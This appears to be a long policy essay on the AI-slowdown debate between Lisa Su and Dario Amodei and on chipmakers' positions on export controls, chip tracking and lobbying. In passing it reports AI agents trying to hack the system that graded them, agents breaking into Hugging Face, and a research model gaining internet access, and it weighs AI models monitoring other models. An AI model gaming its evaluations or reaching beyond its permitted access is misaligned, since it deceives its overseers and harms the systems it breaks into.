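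Musk agreed, saying "Dario is right." Berkowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic rents a lot of data-centre capacity from him. Isaac (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Hassabis also agreed on the need for a slower pace. Neither man seems to have attached a plan or a condition to his support.

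Amodei and Altman both said that pacing did not mean stopping, and Amodei expected that progress would "still seem fast". They therefore disagreed with Su less than the word "slowdown" suggests, though Su wanted the industry to innovate as fast as it could and they did not.

### "Definitely not the answer"

Su had rejected a slowdown before. At South by Southwest, a technology and arts festival in Austin, Texas, an interviewer asked her about AMD's responsibility regarding AI. For people worried about what AI would do, she said, "the answer is not go slower, that is definitely not the answer." Companies had to know the risks, but they "must go faster" and experiment "with a watchful eye". PC Gamer's *If you're 'worried about what AI will do' AMD's Dr. Lisa Su* quotes the remark without giving a year, but it pictures AMD's MI300 accelerator, released in December 2023, so the interview most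 likely took place at the March 2024 festival.

The date matters because she listed AI's risks before any AI agent had broken into another company to improve its test score. She named biased training data, wrong answers, and threats to privacy and intellectual property, all of which a company can work on while it builds its next model.

Amodei didn't want a pause in 2023 either. He writes that the idea made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, and he compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind in 2026, when models had become capable enough both to do serious harm and to be worth studying. Su's answer in Taipei was much the same as at SXSW, with more emphasis on cooperation. She may have good reasons for keeping it, but no report from Taipei includes a reply to either of the developments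 that changed Amodei's mind.

### Su's argument in four steps

Su spoke briefly in Taipei, so any full version of her argument is a reconstruction. It seems to go like this:

1. AI brings large benefits, so delay has a cost.
2. Competition is intense, so companies have to keep innovating quickly.
3. Companies can do safety work while they develop new models.
4. Therefore, if companies cooperate on safety, they can make AI safe without slowing down.

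The men calling for a slowdown accept the first premise. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But delaying these benefits could still be justified. Suppose a one-year slowdown would delay treatments that save 2 million lives a year, and an AI catastrophe would kill 500 million people. The slowdown would save more lives on average than the delay would lose if it cut the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.4 percentage points, since 2 million is 0.4% of 500 million. These numbers are invented, and someone who thinks a catastrophe is almost impossible, or that a slowdown wouldn't prevent one, could reject this argument.

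The second premise is also true, but it gives little support to the conclusion, because competition explains why companies move fast without showing that doing so is safe. *Pacing the Frontier*, which was signed by employees, cites the same competition as the reason a company is unlikely to slow down by itself.

Competition does leave companies some choice. OpenAI put off going public in 2026 while it worked on safety, according to ABC News. Competition can even help safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei says that when a job candidate picks Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is a good argument for Su's kind of competition, but Amodei no longer thinks competition is enough.

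### Whether safety work can keep up

Su's third premise matters most. Her conclusion depends on safety work keeping up with the development of new models. The weaker claim, that the two can happen at the same time, is obviously right, because every frontier developer employs people who work on safety while others build the next model.

Suppose a team of evaluators needs 60 days to study a new model. If the developer finishes a model every 90 days, the team has 30 days to spare. If AI speeds up research so much that a new model arrives every 30 days, the team finishes its first report when the third model is ready, and its second report when the fifth is. The safety work falls further behind with every model, even though the developer has not cut any of it.

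A company could hire more evaluators or use AI to do some of the checking. This is probably Su's best available reply, because if AI speeds up research on capabilities, it may speed up research on safety too. Faster progress also gives researchers better models to study. Pachocki, quoted in Willison (2026), also argues that the world will need powerful, aligned AI to protect infrastructure and stop rogue agents. He calls this the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but says it must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

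If AI checks other AI, people have to trust the AI that does the checking. The agents in July tried to hack the system that graded them. If a developer used models like those to test their successors, it couldn't rely on a good result, and someone would have to check the testing models too. Until researchers can do that reliably, some safety work will take human time.

Aviation offers some support for Su. Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, told the Associated Press that success in AI could be measured as it is for airlines, by being on time and not crashing. Airlines are fast and very safe, so speed and safety can go together. But they got there partly because regulators ground planes that may be dangerous, even if the airline promises to inspect them during flight.

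Anthropic's decisions in November suggest that it no longer relies on doing everything at once. It postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No specific incident prompted the delay, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. A software developer's blog post, *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026), judges that even two weeks would help to stop AI development from running away without review. But 14 days is less than a quarter of the time the evaluators in the example needed.

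### What OpenAI's pause shows

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI described pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had already announced a two-week pause in some of its training in August, when it was also shifting resources to safety. OpenAI's president signed the White House accord during the September pause, which ended five days before Su spoke in Taipei.

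On a strict reading, the pause refutes Su's third premise. One of AMD's largest customers stopped training its models because it decided that it could not make them safe enough while training continued.

But Su didn't rule out pauses, and a company that stops for a few days can still move quickly over a year. The September pause lasted 11 days and the August pause two weeks, for a total of about 25 days, or 7% of a year. The August pause also covered only part of OpenAI's training. AI progress as a whole didn't noticeably slow that autumn either. In November, an AI system solved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

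They are weaker evidence that progress was also safe, because OpenAI stopped after something had gone wrong. The pause showed that the company could stop, and gave it time to deal with the fault. But if the next fault is discovered only when it causes serious harm, an 11-day pause afterwards will come too late to prevent that harm. Amodei hopes instead for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, so that researchers can make progress on alignment, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

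The pause also led to changes that outlasted it. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It also requires one review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. Each review can delay a model, so if OpenAI keeps these practices, its development will always be a little slower, which is close to what Altman had proposed.

### Cooperation as a substitute for slowing down

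Su's conclusion depends on cooperation providing the safety that a slowdown would otherwise provide. Some kinds of cooperation, such as warning a rival about a flaw, take almost no time. Outside evaluators can also work inside a laboratory without delaying its work. Su could support Amodei's first step without contradicting anything she said in Taipei.

Cooperation can make safety cheaper, but shared standards worth having will sometimes slow companies down. If developers agree that nobody will start a large training run without a convincing safety case, sooner or later one of them will fail to write one and have to wait. If no company ever had to wait, the standard would probably be too weak to matter.

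Amodei wants rivals to cooperate partly for this reason. He and Su agree that competition is fierce and cooperation is necessary, but they draw opposite conclusions about speed. His conclusion is easier to defend because a company that slows down alone risks losing customers to its rivals, whereas they would all keep roughly the same positions if they slowed down together.

### Audrey Tang's alternative

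Two weeks before Su's visit, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, suggested avoiding the choice between fast and slow by treating kinds of AI differently. Tang told the Japanese broadcaster BS-TBS that AI was like "means of transport", a term that covers everything from bicycles to rockets, according to SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026). Tang said that kinds known to be safe and useful, such as translation, should keep accelerating, and should get the computing power that would have gone to the least understood kinds.

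Tang's reason is close to the evaluators' problem. People can work out how to check an AI that only folds proteins or only folds clothes. An AI that can do anything is the hardest to check, especially when its users aren't sure what they want it for and let it decide. Writing code, persuading people and solving mathematical problems each need a different kind of check, and if one of these checks falls behind, AI could become impossible to stop.

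The proposal has an advantage over a general slowdown because it keeps many of the benefits Su cares about. It should also be easier for a chipmaker to accept, since Tang wants to move computing power rather than cut it. AMD could go on selling accelerators to companies that build medical or translation models.

But frontier developers spend the most on general models. The same model may translate a letter, help a chemist and look for security flaws, so a developer can't speed up the first ability without speeding up the others. It could train separate models for separate jobs, as Tang recommends, but customers may prefer one model that does everything. Someone would also have to decide which kinds of AI count as safe and check where the computing power goes. Tang's plan sounds gentler than Amodei's, but it would therefore need more government involvement than Su mentioned in Taipei.

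### Who would take the lead

If some developers slow down, others may overtake them. The Trump administration makes this objection about China. Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins," and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the Treasury as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

Amodei thinks a full stop to AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage.

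Whether that is true depends on how long the slowdown lasts and how large the lead is. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead of Chinese ones. If the Americans delay a dangerous level of capability by six weeks, they still reach it more than six months before the Chinese. If they delay it by a year and the Chinese don't slow down, the Chinese reach it four months before they do. So the objection is weak against a short pause like OpenAI's and strong against the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, unless China slows down as well. He includes China in his third step for this reason, but progress on that step is modest. The White House has arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but that is far from an agreement to limit the pace of development.

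The objection also assumes that the winner can control what it has built. If the first country to build a very powerful system loses control of it, being first is no advantage. Amodei concedes that a company at the front accelerates the whole field, so a leader that slows down may also slow its followers a little.

Some critics think Amodei is protecting Anthropic's lead. Berkowitz reports that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya said the essay made the case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Vice President Vance said that companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". The critics have a point about costs, because a large company can afford evaluators and safety cases more easily than a start-up can. But a limit on how fast the best models improve would hold back the leaders first and give everyone else time to catch up, so a company that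 cared only about its lead would be unwise to ask for one.

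## What chipmakers want regulated and what they oppose

Vice President Vance suspects AI companies of asking for rules that suit them. The same suspicion applies to chipmakers, but it is easier to check in their case because they already work under binding regulation.

Rules on AI models, such as the EU's AI Act, mostly bind AMD's customers. Rules on chips, which govern who may buy or use the hardware and where, bind AMD itself. It can't sell its best accelerators to a Chinese company without a licence from the American government. A chipmaker can therefore be relaxed about rules on models and still fight hard over rules on chips.

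### Export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A company that breaks these export controls risks heavy fines, and its employees can go to prison.

BIS decides which chips need a licence mainly by their speed. Its measure, total processing performance, multiplies the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. Under rules from October 2023, a data-centre chip needs a licence if it scores 4,800 or more. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores more than three times that:

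1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, which scores about 2,400 on total processing performance, the measure used in US export rules. AMD sold a similar chip, the MI308. In April 2025 the US government began requiring licences to export those chips to China as well.

Chinese companies could also try to buy chips through subsidiaries abroad. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that these sales also need a licence, wherever the subsidiary is. The article lists AMD's MI350X among the affected chips. Trump officials disputed whether the law had ever allowed these sales.

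Renting chips was harder to stop, because the chips never enter China. A Chinese developer could train a model in a Malaysian data centre and download the result. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to limit remote access in the same way as physical shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

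The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule's two main parts. A data centre that uses advanced chips now needs a licence to provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the final user belongs to an American company.

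Shipments already on their way on 19 November can finish by 21 December, and data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off their Chinese customers. These dates come from AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm of that name. The firm counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out.

Some of that business was probably harmless. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that sells servers in Malaysia, complained that the rule risks "vilifying an entire region" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). His customers had already passed background checks and now face more paperwork. But he also said he was "all for it" if the checks got chips to the right people.

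### Paying to sell to China

The government also takes a share of some sales. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from advanced chips sold to China. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the much stronger H200 there in return for 25%, which drew accusations that he was endangering national security, according to Reuters' *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China* (2025).

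The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the 25% is charged as an import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia owes the tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China. The tariff on a $30,000 chip is $7,500.

A payment like this does little for safety. A Chinese laboratory can train the same models on an H200 whether or not the US Treasury received $7,500 for it. The higher price may put off a few buyers, but the income gives the government a reason to approve more sales.

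Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI308 have so far brought in little income from China. H200 shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Nvidia had licences to sell more, but Chinese restrictions stopped it. AMD's sales of the MI308 in China were about $390 million in the last quarter of 2025, less than 4% of its revenue.

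### Checking where a chip is

A licence achieves little if the buyer sends the chip elsewhere. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is roughly a million chips if each draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling.

Their public evidence is trade data. China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Part of the gap has a legal explanation, because China records servers by where they were made, even if they came through Malaysia, and ordinary servers are legal to sell. But the servers that come through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary ones. This makes large-scale smuggling likely, though it can't confirm the 1.5-gigawatt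 figure, which also relies on the firm's private data.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make companies that export advanced chips prove where the chips are. The Commerce Department would choose among several methods listed in the bill, including inspections, company statements and location signals from the chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that in November negotiators were considering adding the bill to the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December. It was not yet law in early December.

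Rehman, a blogger who admits having no legal experience, points out two weaknesses in the version a House committee passed in March. The department would have up to a year to impose the first requirement. The bill also calls for "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones, so a dishonest owner could move things before the inspectors arrived.

Location signals are the toughest option. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives 2 milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore.

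The method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate by the research centre CSET in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). It can distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not a licensed data centre from an unlicensed one across town. It also can't show who is using the chip, which matters for the rule on remote access.

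Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, which estimates a chip's location from server data and signal delay (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (young cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the tool, but it gave no date for the requirement. The tool covers just over 100,000 GPUs, about a tenth of the number that may have reached China.

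### AMD's positions since 2025

In *Testimony for the Record*, Su (2025) gave the Senate Commerce Committee five priorities for keeping America's lead in AI. Most were ways the government could help the industry grow, such as supporting new data centres, American chip factories and immigration by skilled workers. She asked for "open ecosystems", in which hardware, software and models from different companies work together. The testimony contains nothing about rules for AI models.

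Su's fifth priority was export rules. The Biden administration had written an "AI diffusion" rule that would have capped chip sales to most of the world, and the Trump administration dropped it five days after she testified. Su accepted that the government had to protect national security, but argued that countries without access to American chips would buy alternatives that "may be less advanced today but will mature over time". She wanted rules that were "clear, consistent, and aligned with both competitiveness and security".

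Four months later she publicly disagreed with Amodei, who had spoken just before her at a conference in Washington and said that the United States should ban chip exports to China. Axios' *"Massive ten-year" AI boom is just starting, AMD CEO says* reports that she said AMD's most advanced chips "should be export controlled", but also saw an opportunity to spread AI built on American technology. So she and Amodei disagreed only about the weaker chips, which AMD had just agreed to pay 15% to sell.

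Su next spoke about models in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The White House was then considering a ban on foreign open-source AI. Su told reporters that open source was "a great thing" because it gave people transparency and control (Herrera, 2026, *AMD's Lisa Su defends open-source AI following Hugging Face security breach*). She said that open models had a significant place in the ecosystem and that "we just have to make sure that we manage all pieces of that". She did not say who "we" were or what managing meant, and her later remarks in Taipei were just as vague.

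The break-in gave her a good argument, because Hugging Face had contained it with the help of an open model from a Chinese company. A victim that can run a model on its own machines doesn't have to wait for a frontier developer's permission. But attackers can run open models too, and someone with modest resources can often retrain one to ignore its safeguards.

Vamsi Boppana, AMD's senior vice president for AI, was much more specific. He told Herrera in July that regulatory frameworks might benefit the industry. But he also saw a chance for open-source developers to give their models guardrails and "constitutions", written statements of how a model should behave, so that models could be "self-certified within the open community" without other government regulation. Since this is self-regulation, the headline that AMD wanted AI to police itself would have described his remarks much more accurately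 than it described Su's in October.

Self-certification is easier to verify for open models than for closed ones, because any researcher can download the model and check the certificate. But the certificate covers only the original version. If someone strips out the guardrails and publishes the result under a new name, no one in the community can stop them. Boppana also said that there were "probably greater responsibilities with the creators of models" than with AMD. That position was convenient for AMD as a chipmaker, but it has been less so since November, when the company bought a team that creates models.

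Su's positions on speed, openness and selling American chips abroad have stayed the same. She now also talks about the safety of models, which she left out of her 2025 testimony. Events probably explain most of that change, since reporters in July and October were asking about break-ins and slowdowns. She used to ask the government for help and now says what companies should do for one another, but she still hasn't said what the law should require of them.

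### Nvidia's positions

Jensen Huang has argued more openly than Su about AI's dangers and regulation. At a Paris technology fair in June 2025, he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. He argued that anyone who wanted to develop AI safely should do so in the open instead of "in a dark room". In a podcast interview in early 2026, he said that respected people had done damage by telling end-of-the-world stories about AI, and he questioned the motives of executives who ask governments for more regulation.

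He has been equally blunt about state laws, telling reporters in December 2025 that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt and that a federal law would be wiser. He has therefore publicly favoured federal AI regulation, which Su has not. But he didn't describe what the federal law should contain, and one that replaced state laws could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now.

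Huang still defends open models on safety grounds. He told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that they help researchers "examine and improve AI, including its safety and security" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

Nvidia does not seem to have explained why it signed the accord in September. The most likely reason is that it trains its own models, including the open Nemotron family, so the promises apply to it in a way that they didn't apply to AMD. It may also have wanted goodwill from Trump's administration, which it depends on for export licences. The accord also required little of Nvidia as a chipmaker, since it doesn't commit any company to checking what customers do with its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development* gives the accord's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

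Nvidia used to object strongly to controls built into chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that GPUs should have neither "kill switches", which would let someone disable a chip remotely, nor secret "backdoors". A hacker who found one could use it too. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device with built-in police access, in which researchers soon found flaws. Nvidia also had sales to protect, because the Chinese authorities had just summoned it over suspicions that its H20 chip contained such features.

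Fleet Intelligence reports where a chip is and can't switch it off, so it doesn't contradict Reber's argument. But it does show that a chipmaker can keep track of its products after selling them.

Nvidia's attitude to chip rules changed most in November 2026. Jensen Huang resigned that month after reports that he had an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips. American officials suspect her of spying for China and are investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, a day after Trump called for his return. Orton (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* that Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang but wanted Nvidia to continue investigating its own compliance.

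A week later NVIDIA announced its new tracking requirement and new compliance posts. It said it trusted Congress, working with the administration, to decide which chips companies may sell to "countries of concern" and how many. It also supported a law to give the new remote-access rule a firmer legal basis. These are notable concessions because NVIDIA had spent years arguing against export limits.

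In his statement to two House committees on 1 December, Huang still argued that restrictions could give Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, a protected market in which to grow. He compared this to 5G mobile networks, where Huawei became a world leader. But he also wrote that national security "must set the boundaries" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'*). He said that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them and that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

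The week before, reporters had found Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. The discovery doesn't show who sent the chips or what Nvidia knew, but it makes it hard to maintain that smuggling isn't happening. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used to say with certainty that it wasn't, but he spent much of his nearly 12-hour House interview saying that he did not recall or did not know, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*.

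### The rest of the chip industry

Other chip companies have said much more about exports than about models. In July 2023 the chief executives of Intel and Qualcomm went to Washington with Huang to argue against tighter limits on sales to China. Pat Gelsinger, who then ran Intel, said that China bought a quarter or more of the industry's chips, and that a company that lost those customers would need fewer new plants, including the ones the American government was paying it to build. Neither company seems to have taken a clear position on rules for frontier models. The government has owned about a tenth of Intel since August 2025, so Intel would be lobbying one of its shareholders.

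Arm licenses chip designs to other companies and comes closest to disagreeing with Nvidia on built-in controls. Its chief executive, Rene Haas, told Bloomberg that he worried about people losing control of AI and that there had to be some way to shut a system down. He was talking about AI systems in general and did not propose a law requiring a switch in every chip. On exports he sounds much like Su and Huang. He has argued that restricting access to technology encourages other countries to build their own and makes the market smaller for everyone.

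TSMC is the chipmaker least able to stay out of the matter, because it manufactures the chips. An American rule from January 2025 requires factories to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise or a company trusted by the American government designed it. The rule followed the discovery that processors TSMC had made for another customer were inside Huawei's AI products. According to Morrison Foerster, November's rule narrows the ways a factory can overcome that presumption. TSMC therefore has to investigate its customers on behalf of a foreign government, a duty no chipmaker has for AI models. It generally says that it obeys the law and leaves policy to others.

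The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include AMD and Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

| | Rules on AI models | Rules on chips | Voluntary measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | No stated position on new laws; an executive favours self-certification for open models | Accepts controls on its best chips; wants to sell weaker ones in China | Did not sign the accord |
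| Nvidia | Prefers one federal law to many state laws; defends open models | Supports a law on remote access; still argues for sales to China | Signed the accord; will require location checks at some customers |
| Intel and Qualcomm | No clear position | Argued in 2023 against tighter limits on China | Did not sign the accord |
| Arm | Its chief executive wants a way to shut AI down | Its chief executive thinks export limits shrink the market | Did not sign the accord |
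| TSMC | No clear position | Says it complies | Did not sign the accord |
| SIA | No clear position | Opposes the Chip Security Act | None on AI safety |

### What they do in Washington

Lobbying records are of limited help in checking these positions. American law requires companies to report every quarter how much they spend on lobbying and which bills they discuss with officials, but not which side they take. A company that lists the Chip Security Act in a filing could be trying to block the bill or to strengthen it. Companies' private statements to lawmakers are more revealing when they become public.

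Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the act, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately they could do what it required, even though Nvidia's trade association was telling Congress that tracking might be impossible. Their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review.

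Foster wants the bill to pass and has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. The SIA also represents companies with fewer engineers than Nvidia, and tracking might be much harder for them. But Foster's account became more believable 17 days later, when Nvidia said it would require location checks at some of its customers.

As a member of the SIA, AMD can benefit from the association's opposition without defending it in public, though membership doesn't show that AMD agrees with the letter either. AMD doesn't seem to have announced a location requirement like Nvidia's, although its accelerators fall under the same export rules.

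Huang's lobbying has been most effective in private. On 3 December 2025 he met Trump and, separately, Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee, while technology executives were seeking favourable policies, including limited sales to China (Fortune, 2025). Within a week, Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales. The timing doesn't prove that Huang changed Trump's mind, and one senator was unimpressed. "If I'm looking for someone to give me objective advice" about selling technology to China, the senator said, "he's not it" (Brown, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans*).

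In June 2026 Huang declined to testify at the Senate Banking Committee's public hearing on AI, according to a statement by Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat (*Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang's Declination to Testify*, Senate Banking Committee, 2026). He finally appeared before the committee in public in December, after the Megaspeed affair. Tim Scott, its Republican chairman, asked whether American companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

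Scott's question applies to self-regulation in general. For years the government left Nvidia to do much of the monitoring of its own customers. When the House committees later asked Huang how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had done on the company and why it had stopped selling to it, he did not know or could not recall, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). The committee's Republican majority wrote that list to embarrass him. A chief executive can't remember every customer, and Nvidia's compliance staff may well have the answers. But if a company profits from each sale, its managers have little reason to investigate a buyer who pays on time, even when breaking the rules is a crime.

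### Commercial interest and the reasons companies give

Critics think money explains nearly all of chipmakers' positions on regulation. In testimony published by American Compass, a conservative think tank, one critic told Congress that executives who promote China as a partner had reshaped American policy and put "short-term profit over the national interest". The companies give other reasons, chiefly competition with China, security and open access. Most of these reasons also favour selling more chips, so a company's motives are easier to judge when its stated reason conflicts with its financial interest.

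The argument about Huawei has some force. A Chinese laboratory that builds its software around Nvidia's chips will find it expensive to switch, and every sale Huawei makes pays for its next design. But the argument holds only if China would let its companies depend on American chips when Washington allowed it, and Nvidia's own results suggest it would not. Chinese restrictions stopped Nvidia from making H200 sales for which it had licences. If Beijing means to protect Huawei whatever Washington does, allowing sales will give Nvidia some revenue and China some powerful chips without doing much to hold Huawei back.

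Su's support for controls on AMD's best chips would be stronger evidence that she puts principle over profit if AMD had unsold stock. While AMD can't make enough accelerators to meet demand, it can sell a chip barred from Shanghai to a customer in Texas instead.

Nvidia's concessions have drawbacks for the company, since some customers will resent the tracking and others will wait longer for a licence. But Nvidia announced them the day before Huang faced the House committees, which suggests that political pressure influenced the decision more than a change of mind did. Huang's explanation, that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently", Nvidia's place in geopolitics, could also be true.

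AMD and Nvidia both praise openness but mean different things by it. Both defend open models, which anyone with enough chips can run, so both gain customers from them. Su also wants hardware and software from different companies to work together, which would help AMD take customers from Nvidia. Nvidia's success owes a lot to CUDA, its own software for programming GPUs, which ties customers to its chips. Huang's three principles for American AI leadership mention open models but not open hardware standards. Each company supports openness to the extent that it helps sales, though researchers who don't sell chips defend open models too.

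The chipmakers' opponents have commercial interests as well. According to an NBC report relayed by the Russian agency Sputnik (2026), three companies that wrote to Congress in support of the Chip Security Act, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, develop location-tracking technology. Amodei wrote in July that America "should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China", and his company competes with Chinese developers and needs a great many chips itself. Almost everyone in this debate has a commercial interest, so having one is not enough to discredit an argument.

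Commercial interest better explains what chipmakers leave out. Neither AMD nor Nvidia seems to have endorsed strict limits on training frontier models, which would reduce their sales. Neither seems to have campaigned much against the frontier bills in Congress, perhaps because their customers disagree about them. Anthropic has drafted its own bill, while other customers prefer voluntary promises. A supplier that backed either side would annoy a customer that buys gigawatts of its chips, so Su has a good commercial reason to praise cooperation and say nothing about law.

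Nvidia's support for a law on remote access shows when a chipmaker will ask for binding regulation. Nvidia already has to follow the rule, and a statute would be harder for a court to strike down or a later president to drop. It would also bind AMD, so Nvidia wouldn't lose business to a rival with looser standards. Frontier developers could want a law for the same reasons once safety work becomes expensive enough. AMD would have much less reason to join them, because its customers pay for that work.
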